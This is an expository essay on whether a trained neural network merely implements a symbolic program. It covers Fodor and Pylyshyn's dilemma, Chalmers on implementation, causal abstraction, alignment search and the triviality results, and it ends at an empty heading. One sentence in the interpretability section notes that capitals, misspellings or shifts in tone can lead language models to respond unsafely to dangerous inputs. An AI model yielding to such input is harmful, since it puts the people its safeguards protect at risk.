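# Is a Trained Neural Network Merely an Implementation of a Symbolic Program?

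## Neural networks, symbolic programs and the charge of mere implementation

An artificial neural network is a computing system in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. A symbolic program is a procedure that applies explicit rules to discrete symbols that stand for things in the task, such as letters, words or the variables of an equation. The two seem to have little in common, but networks now write grammatical sentences and working computer code, activities that linguists and computer scientists have long described with rules and symbols. It is not obvious whether such a network carries out a symbolic program, only approximates one, or does something that no symbolic program describes well.

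The dispute took its present shape in the 1980s, when it was about the human mind. Some researchers had begun to model thought with neural networks, an approach called connectionism. Their critics answered that a network could at best be the machinery that runs the mind's symbolic program. Researchers can now ask the same question about language models, where they can read and change every internal number.

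### Units, weights and training

Each unit in a network holds a number, its activation. Connections run between units, and every connection has a strength, its weight, which is a number too. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives the basic arithmetic: the influence of one unit on another is the sending unit's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The receiving unit typically adds up the influences that reach it and passes the sum through a simple function f, so that its own activation is

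f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ).

Suppose two units with activations 0.5 and 1 feed a third through connections with weights 2 and −3. The weighted sum is (2 × 0.5) + (−3 × 1) = −2. If f replaces negative sums with zero, as is common, the third unit has an activation of 0.

Most networks arrange their units in layers. The input layer holds numbers that encode the input, the output layer holds numbers that encode the answer, and the layers in between hold intermediate values. An activation vector is the list of numbers at one layer or, if the input is text, at one layer and one position in the text.

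A neural network's weights are learned in training rather than written by hand. Training starts from arbitrary weights, compares the network's output on an example with the correct output, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation is the usual method for calculating that direction. A large language model is a network whose basic training task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), modern networks have anywhere from millions to trillions of weights, and large language models are routinely trained on trillions of tokens. Nobody specifies what the numbers in the middle layers should stand for, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

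### Reversing a list

A symbolic program needs only one rule to reverse a short list of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. In a list of n letters, the program writes at position i of the output the letter at position n + 1 − i of the input. With Q M Z, n is 3, so output position 1 gets the letter from input position 3 (Z), position 2 keeps M, and position 3 gets Q. Because the rule refers to positions and whatever fills them, rather than to particular letters, it works even on a list that nobody has ever written down.

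A network can learn the same task. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained ten copies of a network in which an encoder turns the list into a single activation vector and a decoder turns that vector into the reversed list. All ten copies reversed every test list, none of which had occurred in training. The decoder gets information about the list only from the vector, so the vector must encode both which letters the list contains and the position of each. But the vector is a row of decimals, and the network's design doesn't reserve any part of it for "the letter at position 2".

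Correct answers do not show how the network arrives at them. A lookup table with 26³ = 17,576 entries could reverse every list of three letters without any rule about positions. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, discuss the same difficulty using the philosopher Gareth Evans's toy language, which has ten names and ten predicates, and therefore a hundred sentences. A speaker who knows the twenty words and a way of combining them would behave the same on those sentences as one who has learnt a hundred separate meanings. W. V. O. Quine and others doubted that evidence could ever distinguish the two speakers. Evans thought it could, either by introducing a new name in one sentence and testing whether the speaker understands it in the others, or, in principle, by examining the speaker's internal states.

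The unseen lists in the reversal experiment are a test of roughly the former sort. They rule out a bare table of the training lists, but not some other numerical procedure that also generalizes. Researchers routinely look inside networks, though this was hardly an option with Evans's speakers.

### What "program" has to mean here

Every network is a program in a trivial sense, because it runs on a computer using code that someone has written to multiply matrices of weights by vectors of activations. The code consists of explicit instructions, but its variables stand for weights and activations, not for letters or positions. With other weights of the same size, the same code could sort lists or produce nonsense, so the code cannot explain why this particular network reverses lists.

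Smolensky remarks that the weights "play the role of the program in a conventional computer". This is more accurate, since the weights do determine which task the network performs, but a matrix of weights is not by itself a rule about letters. To implement a symbolic program in the disputed sense, the network would need internal states that stand for Q, M and the positions in the list, and those states would have to change as the reversal rule prescribes.

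The critics of connectionism show most clearly how much this demands. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the most influential attack on the approach, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They define what they call a Classical system by two claims. The first is that some of its representations have other representations as parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they are arranged. The second is that its processes operate on representations according to that structure.

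Their example is a pair of machines that both infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on it, the machine writes P. The same operation works on "A&B" and on "(AvBvC)&(DvEvF)", because only the form matters. In the connectionist machine, a node labelled "A&B" is connected to a node labelled "A", and exciting the first excites the second. The expression "A&B" on the tape literally contains an "A", but the node labelled "A&B" has no part that means A. The labels are there for the human reader, and swapping them would not change how the machine runs.

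Fodor and Pylyshyn require that the physical counterparts of the symbols, and of their structure, cause the system's behaviour. Showing that an observer can read the letters off a trained network's activation vector would therefore not be enough; the later steps of the computation must depend on those letters. However, Fodor and Pylyshyn do not require the rules to be written down. A Classical machine can have its whole program wired in, and only the data it operates on must be explicit. So a network that reverses lists need not store the sentence "reverse the list" to count as Classical, but it must represent the list explicitly.

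### Which level the dispute is about

Much confusion comes from mixing up descriptions at different levels. The usual remedy is a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, which Griffiths and colleagues summarize. Marr's computational level concerns what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and processes the system uses to reach that solution, or something near it. The implementation level concerns how those representations and processes exist physically. This last name is unfortunate here, because "implementation" also means a relation between a system and a program.

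For list reversal, the problem is to give the letters back in the opposite order. Different algorithms can do this with identical output. A program can compute positions as above, or it can pile the letters up as they arrive and then take them off the top. The physical level is the electronics.

There is little dispute about the two outer levels. Nobody denies that a chip doing arithmetic underlies the network's behaviour. At the other end, even Griffiths and colleagues, who think neural networks have weakened the case for symbols in theories of mental processing, grant that symbolic systems describe well the problems that minds and networks have to solve. They point out that these networks learn from data that symbolic systems generated, such as natural language, computer code and mathematics. If a network learns to approximate a grammar, the grammar helps explain its behaviour, whatever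 the mechanism.

That leaves the algorithmic level, and the whole dispute can be restated as a disagreement about whether weights and activations belong there. Griffiths and colleagues think they do. In their view, the network's numerical processes are how the solution comes about, and they come extremely close to a symbolic system without perfectly reproducing it. Fodor and Pylyshyn would place these processes at the implementation level. They compare networks to the VAX, a computer of the period. A VAX is itself a network in which excitation spreads and threshold-like elements change state, yet it handles representations with the ordinary architecture of a stored-program computer. The comparison seems to show that describing a system as a network leaves its algorithm open, so network-like parts neither rule out a symbolic algorithm nor guarantee one.

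### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The argument that gave the charge of "mere implementation" its force starts from the premise that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs. (The wording comes from Griffiths and colleagues; Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example is John, who loves the girl.) The ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand related ones, whereas someone memorizing a phrase book can learn any line without the rest.

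Fodor and Pylyshyn chose systematicity as their premise with some care. An older argument relied on productivity, the claim that a speaker can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had refused to grant this, pointing to how badly people cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity requires no claim about infinity, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that it holds even for animals. It would be odd to find an animal that could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could not learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

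The next premise is that this connection exists because thoughts are built from parts. If the thought that dogs chase cats consists of parts for dogs, chasing and cats, arranged in a certain way, then anyone who has it already has all the materials for the thought that cats chase dogs, provided the parts mean the same in both. Without parts, the connection is unexplained. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a proposal on which the mind has a single, indivisible feature for "John as the one who acts" and another for "John as the one acted upon". They say that because the two features share no element for John, they are no more closely related to each other than either is to "has a handle". A mind that worked this way might have one thought and lack the other.

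They then claim that nothing else would work, writing that "there don't seem to be any others on offer". This is an inference to the best available explanation, and it holds only until someone produces a rival explanation.

Either a network's representations have constituent structure to which its processes respond, or they do not. If they do not, the network cannot explain why thought is systematic, so it fails as a theory of thought. If they do, the network meets the definition of a Classical system, and connectionism has supplied an account of how the symbolic theory runs on a certain kind of machinery. Later papers state this dilemma more starkly. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) divides networks by their representations. It calls networks with unstructured representations "mere associationism" and holds that those with complex representations are uninformative about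 cognition because they concern only its implementation. *Systematicity redux* focuses instead on whether connectionism explains systematicity. It argues that connectionism is inadequate if it fails to do so, and no alternative to the symbolic theory if it succeeds by implementing that theory.

An implementation is "mere" if its lower-level details add nothing to the explanation of behaviour that the program already gives. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not regard work on implementation as worthless, and they agree that it is better to understand both a psychological principle and its realization in the brain than only one of them. But they argue that a psychologist who has the program already has the theory of thinking.

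Griffiths and colleagues report that some critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument have built specialized networks that are more systematic than the pair thought possible, while others have argued that people are less systematic than the pair claimed. Ordinary networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data often fail to generalize systematically, and newer architectures alone have not fixed this. Large language models do considerably better, and practice recombining familiar parts during training helps even small networks.

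The argument also changes when it is applied to a trained network instead of a theory of the mind. A language model is an object whose behaviour needs explaining, and it need not be a theory of anything. If it handles "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" equally well, Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning implies that it has constituents inside it. If researchers looked and found none, the model would be a counterexample to the claim that only constituents explain systematicity. The horn of the dilemma that was supposed to refute connectionism, that networks without constituents cannot explain systematicity, thus becomes an empirical claim that can be tested. The other horn, that a network with constituents merely implements a symbolic program, is harder to escape. It assumes that such a network must realize the symbolic theory exactly, not just approximately, which Smolensky and others reject.

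### Eliminativism, implementationalism and limitivism

This dispute has produced three positions. One of them, eliminativism, holds that theories about networks should replace symbolic theories. McCoy and colleagues attribute it to Rumelhart, McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, and quote a later paper in which McClelland and others call symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading". Blutner, in *Neural Networks, Penalty Logic and Optimality Theory*, cites the philosopher Patricia Churchland for the same view and notes that giving up symbols also means giving up the transparency of symbolic explanations. Fodor and Pylyshyn use "Eliminativist" differently, for someone who wants to do without representations altogether. By that standard they count the connectionists as opponents of eliminativism, since connectionists say what the states of their networks represent.

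Implementationalism holds that a network can show symbol-like behaviour only by implementing a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn are its standard representatives, and McCoy and colleagues also include the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that noisy or graded behaviour is compatible with a system of all-or-nothing rules, because behaviour always depends on both the symbolic process and the medium in which it runs. They add that even practical rule-based programs often use continuous quantities to determine which rule will fire. Irregular output is therefore weak evidence against a symbolic program, but it is stronger evidence if the irregularities have a pattern of their own that comes from the network's numerical computations.

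Limitivism is the view that neural networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice realize them only approximately. Smolensky introduced it with an analogy to Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues now defend it for trained networks, including large language models. Blutner's "integrative" position, on which symbols are a large-scale description of a connectionist system, is closely related.

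Smolensky had trouble making room for a middle view. Of the commentators on his article, David Touretzky thought he was defining "the eliminative stance", while Hanson found a "strong implementational" view in it. Smolensky called the error behind these readings the Extremist Fallacy, which is the belief that anyone who rejects one extreme must hold the other or be incoherent. He also listed another position, revisionism, which holds that studying networks leads to corrections in the symbolic theory and that the corrected theory is exactly right. In a popular version of revisionism, the mind is a symbolic system that uses networks for certain tasks, such as perception or memory.

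Different positions may be correct for different networks or tasks. A small network trained on one clean task might implement a program exactly while a language model only approximates one, and the answer might differ between arithmetic and conversation within a single model. However, defenders of implementationalism state it as a general claim, so one clear case of symbol-like behaviour without an underlying symbol system would count against it.

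### What hangs on it for interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained networks produce their outputs, and its results often somewhat resemble programs. Griffiths and colleagues describe a result about sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to …", which a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers found components that detect the repeated name, components that suppress it, and components that copy the remaining name. One could write this procedure in a few lines of code with names as its symbols.

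If the network merely implements those lines, they could be the whole explanation of what it does with such sentences. A researcher could then set the activations aside, because the program would already predict every answer and the strength of any activation would add nothing. If the network only approximates the program, the lines explain most of the behaviour, but explaining the residual that the program fails to predict requires the network's own numbers. If the eliminativists are right, the program is a convenient story that will mislead anyone who relies on it in a new case.

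The example gives some reason for doubt. Griffiths and colleagues note that this circuit breaks under small changes of syntax that would not affect a general rule about repeated names. They also mention that capital letters, misspellings or a shift in tone can lead language models to respond unsafely to dangerous inputs. A program whose symbols are words and their grammatical roles would not represent capitalization, so someone who recovered such a program and took it for the entire mechanism would not predict the failure that capitals can cause. A better program with more symbols might cover these cases as well.

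All of this depends on the choice of symbols. McCoy and colleagues warn that an analysis will fail if it starts from wrong assumptions about a network's basic units, for instance by examining neurons one at a time when the network encodes information in directions that involve several neurons. Experiments alone also won't determine which of the three positions fits a given network. Griffiths and colleagues, who expect the truth to lie between full implementation and the elimination of symbols, say that the work also needs a philosophical account of when one type of system implements another.

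## What it takes for a network to implement a program

Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about what it takes for a physical system to implement a program. Under the simplest definition, a system implements a program over a period of time if some function f maps the system's physical states to the program's states so that whenever the system passes from state p to state q, the program passes from f(p) to f(q). This works well for an ordinary computer, where f maps voltage patterns to the values of variables. But because the definition puts no limit on f, nearly any object counts as implementing nearly any program.

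### The rock and the wall

The philosopher Hilary Putnam based a proof on this weakness in his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers sets out the proof and replies to it. The proof is about finite-state automata, programs with a fixed set of states and a table of which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B.

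Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Let s₁ be the set of exact physical conditions the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Outside radiation keeps altering the rock, so it is never in exactly the same condition twice and the seven sets don't overlap. Now let the physical state a be "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and let b be "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". If f maps a to A and b to B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any other automaton that takes no input. John Searle argued in 1990, in less detail, that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar under a suitable interpretation.

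Rocks lack the right inputs and outputs for most programs, and Putnam accepted this limit. He claimed instead that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has those inputs and outputs. This claim is more damaging for neural networks. If it were true, a network that reverses lists would implement every program for reversing them, and examining its internals could not narrow down which one it implements.

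### Counterfactuals and separate parts

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only the states the rock actually went through, which match a single run of the program. An automaton's table specifies what follows every state, including states that a particular run never reaches. To implement a transition from A to B, a system in any state that f maps to A must go on to a state that f maps to B, however it got there. Slightly different surroundings at 12:03 could have put the rock into a state that Putnam's mapping doesn't cover. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is an unnatural state, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

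The stricter requirement is still easier to meet than it looks. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial, even a rock fitted with them, implements every automaton without input, including the automaton's counterfactual transitions. A clock is any part that reliably runs through a fixed sequence, and a dial is any part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock provides reliable transitions, and the dial provides extra states for the rows of the automaton's table that the run never reaches.

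Programs with input are harder to fake, because the same state must lead to different next states depending on the input. But a system that records all its inputs can still fake them, because each history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, and f can map that state to whichever state the program would be in after the same history. For example, one machine might output 0 for every input, while another tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine is given a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as an implementation of the second machine's program.

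Chalmers therefore turns to programs whose states have parts, which he introduced in 1994 as combinatorial-state automata. A state of such a program is a list of values, one for each variable, and a table specifies how each new value depends on the old ones. In an implementation, each variable must have its own physical region, and the physical transitions must match the table for every combination of values.

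A record of inputs is no longer enough. If the region for one variable records only its own past, it cannot respond correctly when the other variables take values from a different past. Every region would have to record the previous state of all the regions. With three variables, the system would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

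So no realistic system satisfies the definition through this trick. But Chalmers grants that his definition still counts the gigantic system as an implementation, and that it shouldn't. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism to underlie each transition, but doesn't settle how to make this precise. He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory stores the same variable in different places at different times.

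In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop disputes the appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. The issue is hardest for theories of consciousness, because it is puzzling how transitions that never occur could affect experience. It is less troubling for a trained network, because an explanation of the network's behaviour is meant to cover inputs the network has not yet received.

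### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study networks can test the counterfactuals directly, an advantage over philosophers who study rocks, because they can set any activation to any value and run the network again. Their notion of implementation is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) offers as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

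The theory of causal abstraction treats both the program and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables in which some determine others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any program can take this form. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and lets the variables that depend on it change accordingly. A program is a causal abstraction of a network if network states can be mapped to program states so that matching interventions have matching effects. In the strict version, each program variable has its own set of neurons and the sets don't overlap, much as Chalmers gives each variable its own region.

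Nobody can try every intervention on a large network. Researchers mostly use interchange interventions, in which they run the network on one input and replace an internal state with the corresponding state from a run on another input. They then check whether the output changes as it should if the network implements the program.

### Swapping a partial sum

A program takes three numbers, a, b and c, computes s = a + b, and outputs s + c. For the input (1, 2, 3), s is 3 and the output is 6. Suppose a network has learnt to add three numbers, and a researcher thinks that a certain group of its activations holds s. She runs the network on (4, 5, 6), where s is 9, and records those activations. Then she runs it on (1, 2, 3), replaces the same activations with the recorded ones, and lets the remaining layers run. In the program, replacing s with 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12.

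If the network also answers 12, it passes this test, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because every number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). Activations that carried a and c would therefore also produce 12 (4 + 2 + 6). If the other input were (4, 6, 10), activations that carry a + b would give 13, while those that carry a and c would give 16. Because one swap proves little, a good test uses many varied pairs of inputs.

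An answer of 6 would mean that the swap made no difference. The network might not use these activations to reach its answer, or it might have a second copy of the sum elsewhere. Either is possible even if an observer can read a + b off the activations perfectly, so testing Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that symbols cause behaviour requires an intervention.

An answer of 10 is harder to interpret. Copying one of the three inputs across would give 9, copying two would give 12, and copying all three would give 15, so 10 matches none of these. The activations affect the answer, but not as the variable s would. They may hold only part of the sum while other activations hold the rest, or the swap may have created a combination of activations that no ordinary input produces.

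Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the program's. If the outputs match after 930 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 93%. The score counts both 6 and 10 as misses, although finer measures of approximate fit could distinguish them. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, perfect scores are rare enough in practice that work on large networks can be seen as aiming only for approximate causal abstraction.

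### Alignment maps and the search for them

A variable need not be held in whole neurons. Suppose a network adds three numbers, where s is the sum of the first two and c is the third. One layer has two neurons with activations h₁ = s + 2c and h₂ = 2s − c, and the later layers compute the answer as (3h₁ + h₂)/5. The input (1, 2, 3) gives activations of 9 and 3, so the answer is (27 + 3)/5 = 6. The input (4, 5, 6) gives activations of 21 and 12. Replacing s in the first run with its value from the second should change the answer to 9 + 3 = 12, but no choice of neurons to copy from the second run does this. Copying h₁ gives 13.2, copying h₂ gives 7.8, and copying both gives 15.

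However, the two neurons together encode s and c, because (h₁ + 2h₂)/5 always equals s and (2h₁ − h₂)/5 always equals c. A researcher can convert the activations into these two quantities, set s to 9, leave c at 3, and convert back. Both activations become 15, and the answer is (45 + 15)/5 = 12.

The conversion is an alignment map φ, a function that turns a layer's activation vector into another vector of the same length, from which one can always recover the original. The researcher assigns separate blocks of the new coordinates to the program's variables and may leave some coordinates unused. An interchange intervention then swaps a block of coordinates instead of a set of neurons. This answers Chalmers's worry about separate regions, since the variables stay separate in the new coordinates even when they share neurons.

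*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for finding φ. The researcher chooses a program, a layer, and the number of coordinates for each variable. The search starts from some initial φ, performs swaps on many pairs of inputs, and compares the network's outputs with the program's. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train networks, then adjusts φ to reduce the error while the network's weights stay fixed. Finally, the researcher measures the accuracy on pairs not used in the search.

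The original method allows only orthogonal maps, which are linear maps that rotate or reflect the vector of activations without distorting it. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later variant that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

The original experiments found perfect alignments for variables that represent whether two things are equal and whether one word entails another. Unlike the block for equality, which did not break up into the things compared, the block for entailment consisted of smaller parts that carried the identities of the words. A block for s could likewise keep a and b separate and add them only at the end. It would pass every swap of s, and under the definition this is a genuine pass, because a and b determine s. But it would be misleading to say that the network computes a + b as an intermediate step, so even when the score is high, researchers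 also need to check what the block contains.

### How triviality returns

A search that adjusts φ until the answers are right might be building the program into φ instead of finding it in the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this can happen if φ is unrestricted. They show that, under five assumptions, any program for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, at least for interventions that use values arising from actual inputs, so interchange accuracy would be 100%.

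The proof gives each program variable a single coordinate, so it assumes that the network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the variables in the right order, with one neuron to spare in each layer. It also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are, and that two different inputs never produce the same activation vector at any layer, so each vector identifies its input. There are far more real numbers than such vectors, so φ can give every vector its own number in every coordinate, and any single coordinate then identifies the entire vector.

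Swapping a coordinate creates a mixture that no ordinary run produces, and φ has to convert it back into activations. The proof assumes that, at every layer and for every possible answer, some activation vector makes the rest of the network give that answer clearly. Small changes to such a vector don't change the answer, so infinitely many vectors give it, and φ can map each mixture to an unused vector that gives the answer the program requires. The remaining assumption, that the network solves the task, covers runs without a swap.

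In the addition example, the mixture contains one number that identifies (4, 5, 6) and others that identify (1, 2, 3). The map φ sends this mixture to an activation vector from which the network outputs 12. The network may never have added a to b, because the arithmetic happened in φ.

This is Chalmers's gigantic false implementation again, in which each part records the state of all the others. He could dismiss it because of its size, but a single real number can record any amount of information. Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct, but their proof does not account for the limited precision with which actual computers store activations. The theorem also shows only that a suitable φ exists and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

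### What unrestricted maps find in practice

To see how much of this holds for learnable maps, Sutter and colleagues repeated an experiment from the original work on distributed alignment search. The network receives four vectors and must determine whether "the first equals the second" and "the third equals the fourth" are both true or both false. It has three layers of 16 neurons and answers more than 99% of cases correctly. The program under test makes the two comparisons separately and then compares the results.

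With a linear map φ, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which seems to show where in the network the two comparisons are available. When φ was a non-linear map, an invertible ten-layer network, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

For another program, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their φ. When they trained φ on only 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99% accuracy on those examples, but with 1,280,000 examples it never rose above 55%, even on the training data. The theorem's perfect map may well exist here, but a φ of this size cannot learn it, so "any program" overstates what researchers will find in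 practice.

The results for language models are more striking. The task, as in the previous section, was to complete a sentence with whichever of two names had occurred only once. The program has a single inner variable that records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it uses this variable to pick the answer. The experiment used Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only those with 160 million and 410 million learnt the task.

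Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the program with models of every size. The alignment was perfect on models with random weights and somewhat worse on the fully trained small models. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer φ aligned the program with it at near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including before the first step. If causal abstraction with such a φ were enough for implementation, a model would implement a program for a task it cannot do.

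### Several explanations for one network

Even under strict limits on φ, more than one program can pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several formulas express XOR, such as "a or b, and not both" and "a without b, or b without a". These formulas have different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which one a network follows.

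The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tested every way of assigning the intermediate steps of two candidate formulas to sets of neurons. Not counting assignments already covered by a broader one, 159 had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each formula. These assignments used the neurons as they were, without an elaborate φ.

They also searched in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons in each part as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, or circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

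As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with formulas. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to four gates.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ, but they think someone would have to show why. They also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search its earlier layers, so the number of circuits in the whole network is unknown.

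Some of this is compatible with the idea of implementation. Chalmers thinks a single system commonly implements several programs, as a computer does when it runs two at once. Most of the 159 assignments must share a formula and differ only in where they place it. But the two XOR formulas are rival accounts, at the same level of detail, of how the same answer comes about, and both pass the usual test.

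### Limits on the map and what they cost

The most common reply to the triviality result is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, because a linear φ cannot give every activation vector an arbitrary code. The experiments offer some support for this choice. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved, while the eight-layer map was near-perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this result appealing but admit that they cannot turn it into a formal argument. They also found that the linear map's accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's, so even a linear φ may learn some of the task by itself.

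Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence against this as a general rule. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, store sequences non-linearly. If a linear search fails to find a variable, the network might not compute it, or might encode it in a way that no linear map can isolate. Researchers also cannot establish that representations are linear by using a method that assumes they are.

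A linear φ can still handle some curved arrangements. For example, language models place the days of the week around a circle, and a linear φ can give that variable the two coordinates in which the circle lies. Researchers can also restrict the form of the encoding further, as they do with edits based on tensor products, but they may then miss anything that does not fit that form.

Another option is to allow non-linear maps but penalize complex ones. This preserves information that a single score leaves out. For the 410-million-weight model, maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training, so a good alignment required less complex maps as the model learnt. This is consistent with training making the variable more accessible.

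But it is unclear how much extra accuracy should justify adding a layer to φ. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. They proposed correcting for what a probe can memorize, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring the description length that a probe needs. According to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled the argument. A related safeguard is to run the search on an untrained copy of the network, where a high score cannot reflect learning. This exposes worthless results, but a low score on the copy does not prove that a high score on the trained network is genuine.

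The most promising reply, to my mind's eye of the evidence, is generalization.

The theorem's φ is an extreme case of overfitting, built around the exact inputs and network, so it should fail on anything new. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, accuracy was indeed low.

An ordinary test on unseen examples is not enough, however. The maps that aligned untrained models so well had passed one because the test sentences resembled the training sentences. The researcher has to choose what to withhold based on what the program's variables should cover. A variable for the order of names should work for any names, and a variable for a + b should work for numbers outside the range used in the search. Even a φ that captures exactly what the network does can fail on withheld examples because of the network's own errors. If the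 network adds small numbers correctly but large ones badly, a φ trained on small numbers will fail on large ones.

All of these limits make Chalmers's suggestion of a uniform causal mechanism somewhat more specific, since they exclude maps that handle each case separately. They are less effective at ruling out rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the explanation with the fewest components, but in their experiments several explanations still remained, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different algorithm. They find it more promising to require an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including those it would otherwise leave out. Another option is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it, even if it is not unique.

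That last option is reasonable for an engineer, but it weakens the claim that the network merely implements a program. Anyone who makes that claim has to say which program, and if two programs with different intermediate steps pass every test, neither alone can explain why the network passes the tests for both. The claim must also specify which maps between network and program are allowed and which inputs it covers, because a network can implement a program under one choice and fail to under another. Even then, a score of 93% counts as implementation only in a loose sense.

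## The argument that symbolic models capture only large-scale patterns

When a program predicts 93% of a network's responses to interventions, the other 7% still need explaining. In 1988 Smolensky gave a reason to expect such gaps even when the test is sound and the network is not a faulty copy of the program. In his view, exact laws hold for a network's numerical activations, while symbolic rules describe its behaviour well only under some conditions. He was writing about networks as models of the mind, but most of his argument applies to trained networks too.

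### The argument step by step

Smolensky begins by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. A beginner in physics who works through a problem with memorized laws follows explicit instructions one at a time, and a symbolic program models this well. A fluent speaker, or an expert who sees the answer at once, does not consciously follow rules. Smolensky calls whatever produces this second kind of behaviour the intuitive processor. Proponents of symbolic theories assumed that the intuitive processor runs unconscious rules that are much like the conscious ones and use the same concepts. Connectionists tended to reject this assumption because programs built on it were too brittle, because common sense and much expertise seemed impractical to write down as rules, and because the assumption gave almost no insight into how the brain represents knowledge.

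His alternative amounts to the following argument:

1. The state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and precise equations govern how these numbers change.
2. A concept such as "coffee" is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The numbers in the equations therefore stand for features finer than concepts.
3. The effect of one pattern on another follows from the equations, but in general one can calculate it only approximately. There are no complete, formal and precise laws that relate concepts to concepts.
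4. Symbolic programs state their rules in terms of concepts, so they cannot describe the processor completely and precisely.
5. If a network merely implemented a symbolic program, the program would give an exact and complete account of its behaviour at the level of concepts.
6. The intuitive processor is therefore not a mere implementation of a symbolic program, and the exact explanation of what it does lies at the level of the units.

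The first three steps are hypotheses. Smolensky says he is working out their consequences rather than arguing that they are true, and he expected a serious empirical test to be at least a decade away.

He illustrates the second step with an example that Pylyshyn had put to connectionists in a debate. To find a network's representation of coffee, one subtracts its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. If the units stand for features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odour" and "brown liquid touching porcelain", all three remain after the subtraction, but the last is specific to coffee in a cup. Starting from a can of coffee would leave a somewhat different pattern, and starting from a man with coffee would leave another. In a symbolic program every occurrence of the symbol COFFEE is the same, so a rule about coffee applies to all of them. The network has only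 a family of similar patterns. Because these patterns overlap only partly, their effects are similar but not identical.

### Newton's laws and Ohm's law

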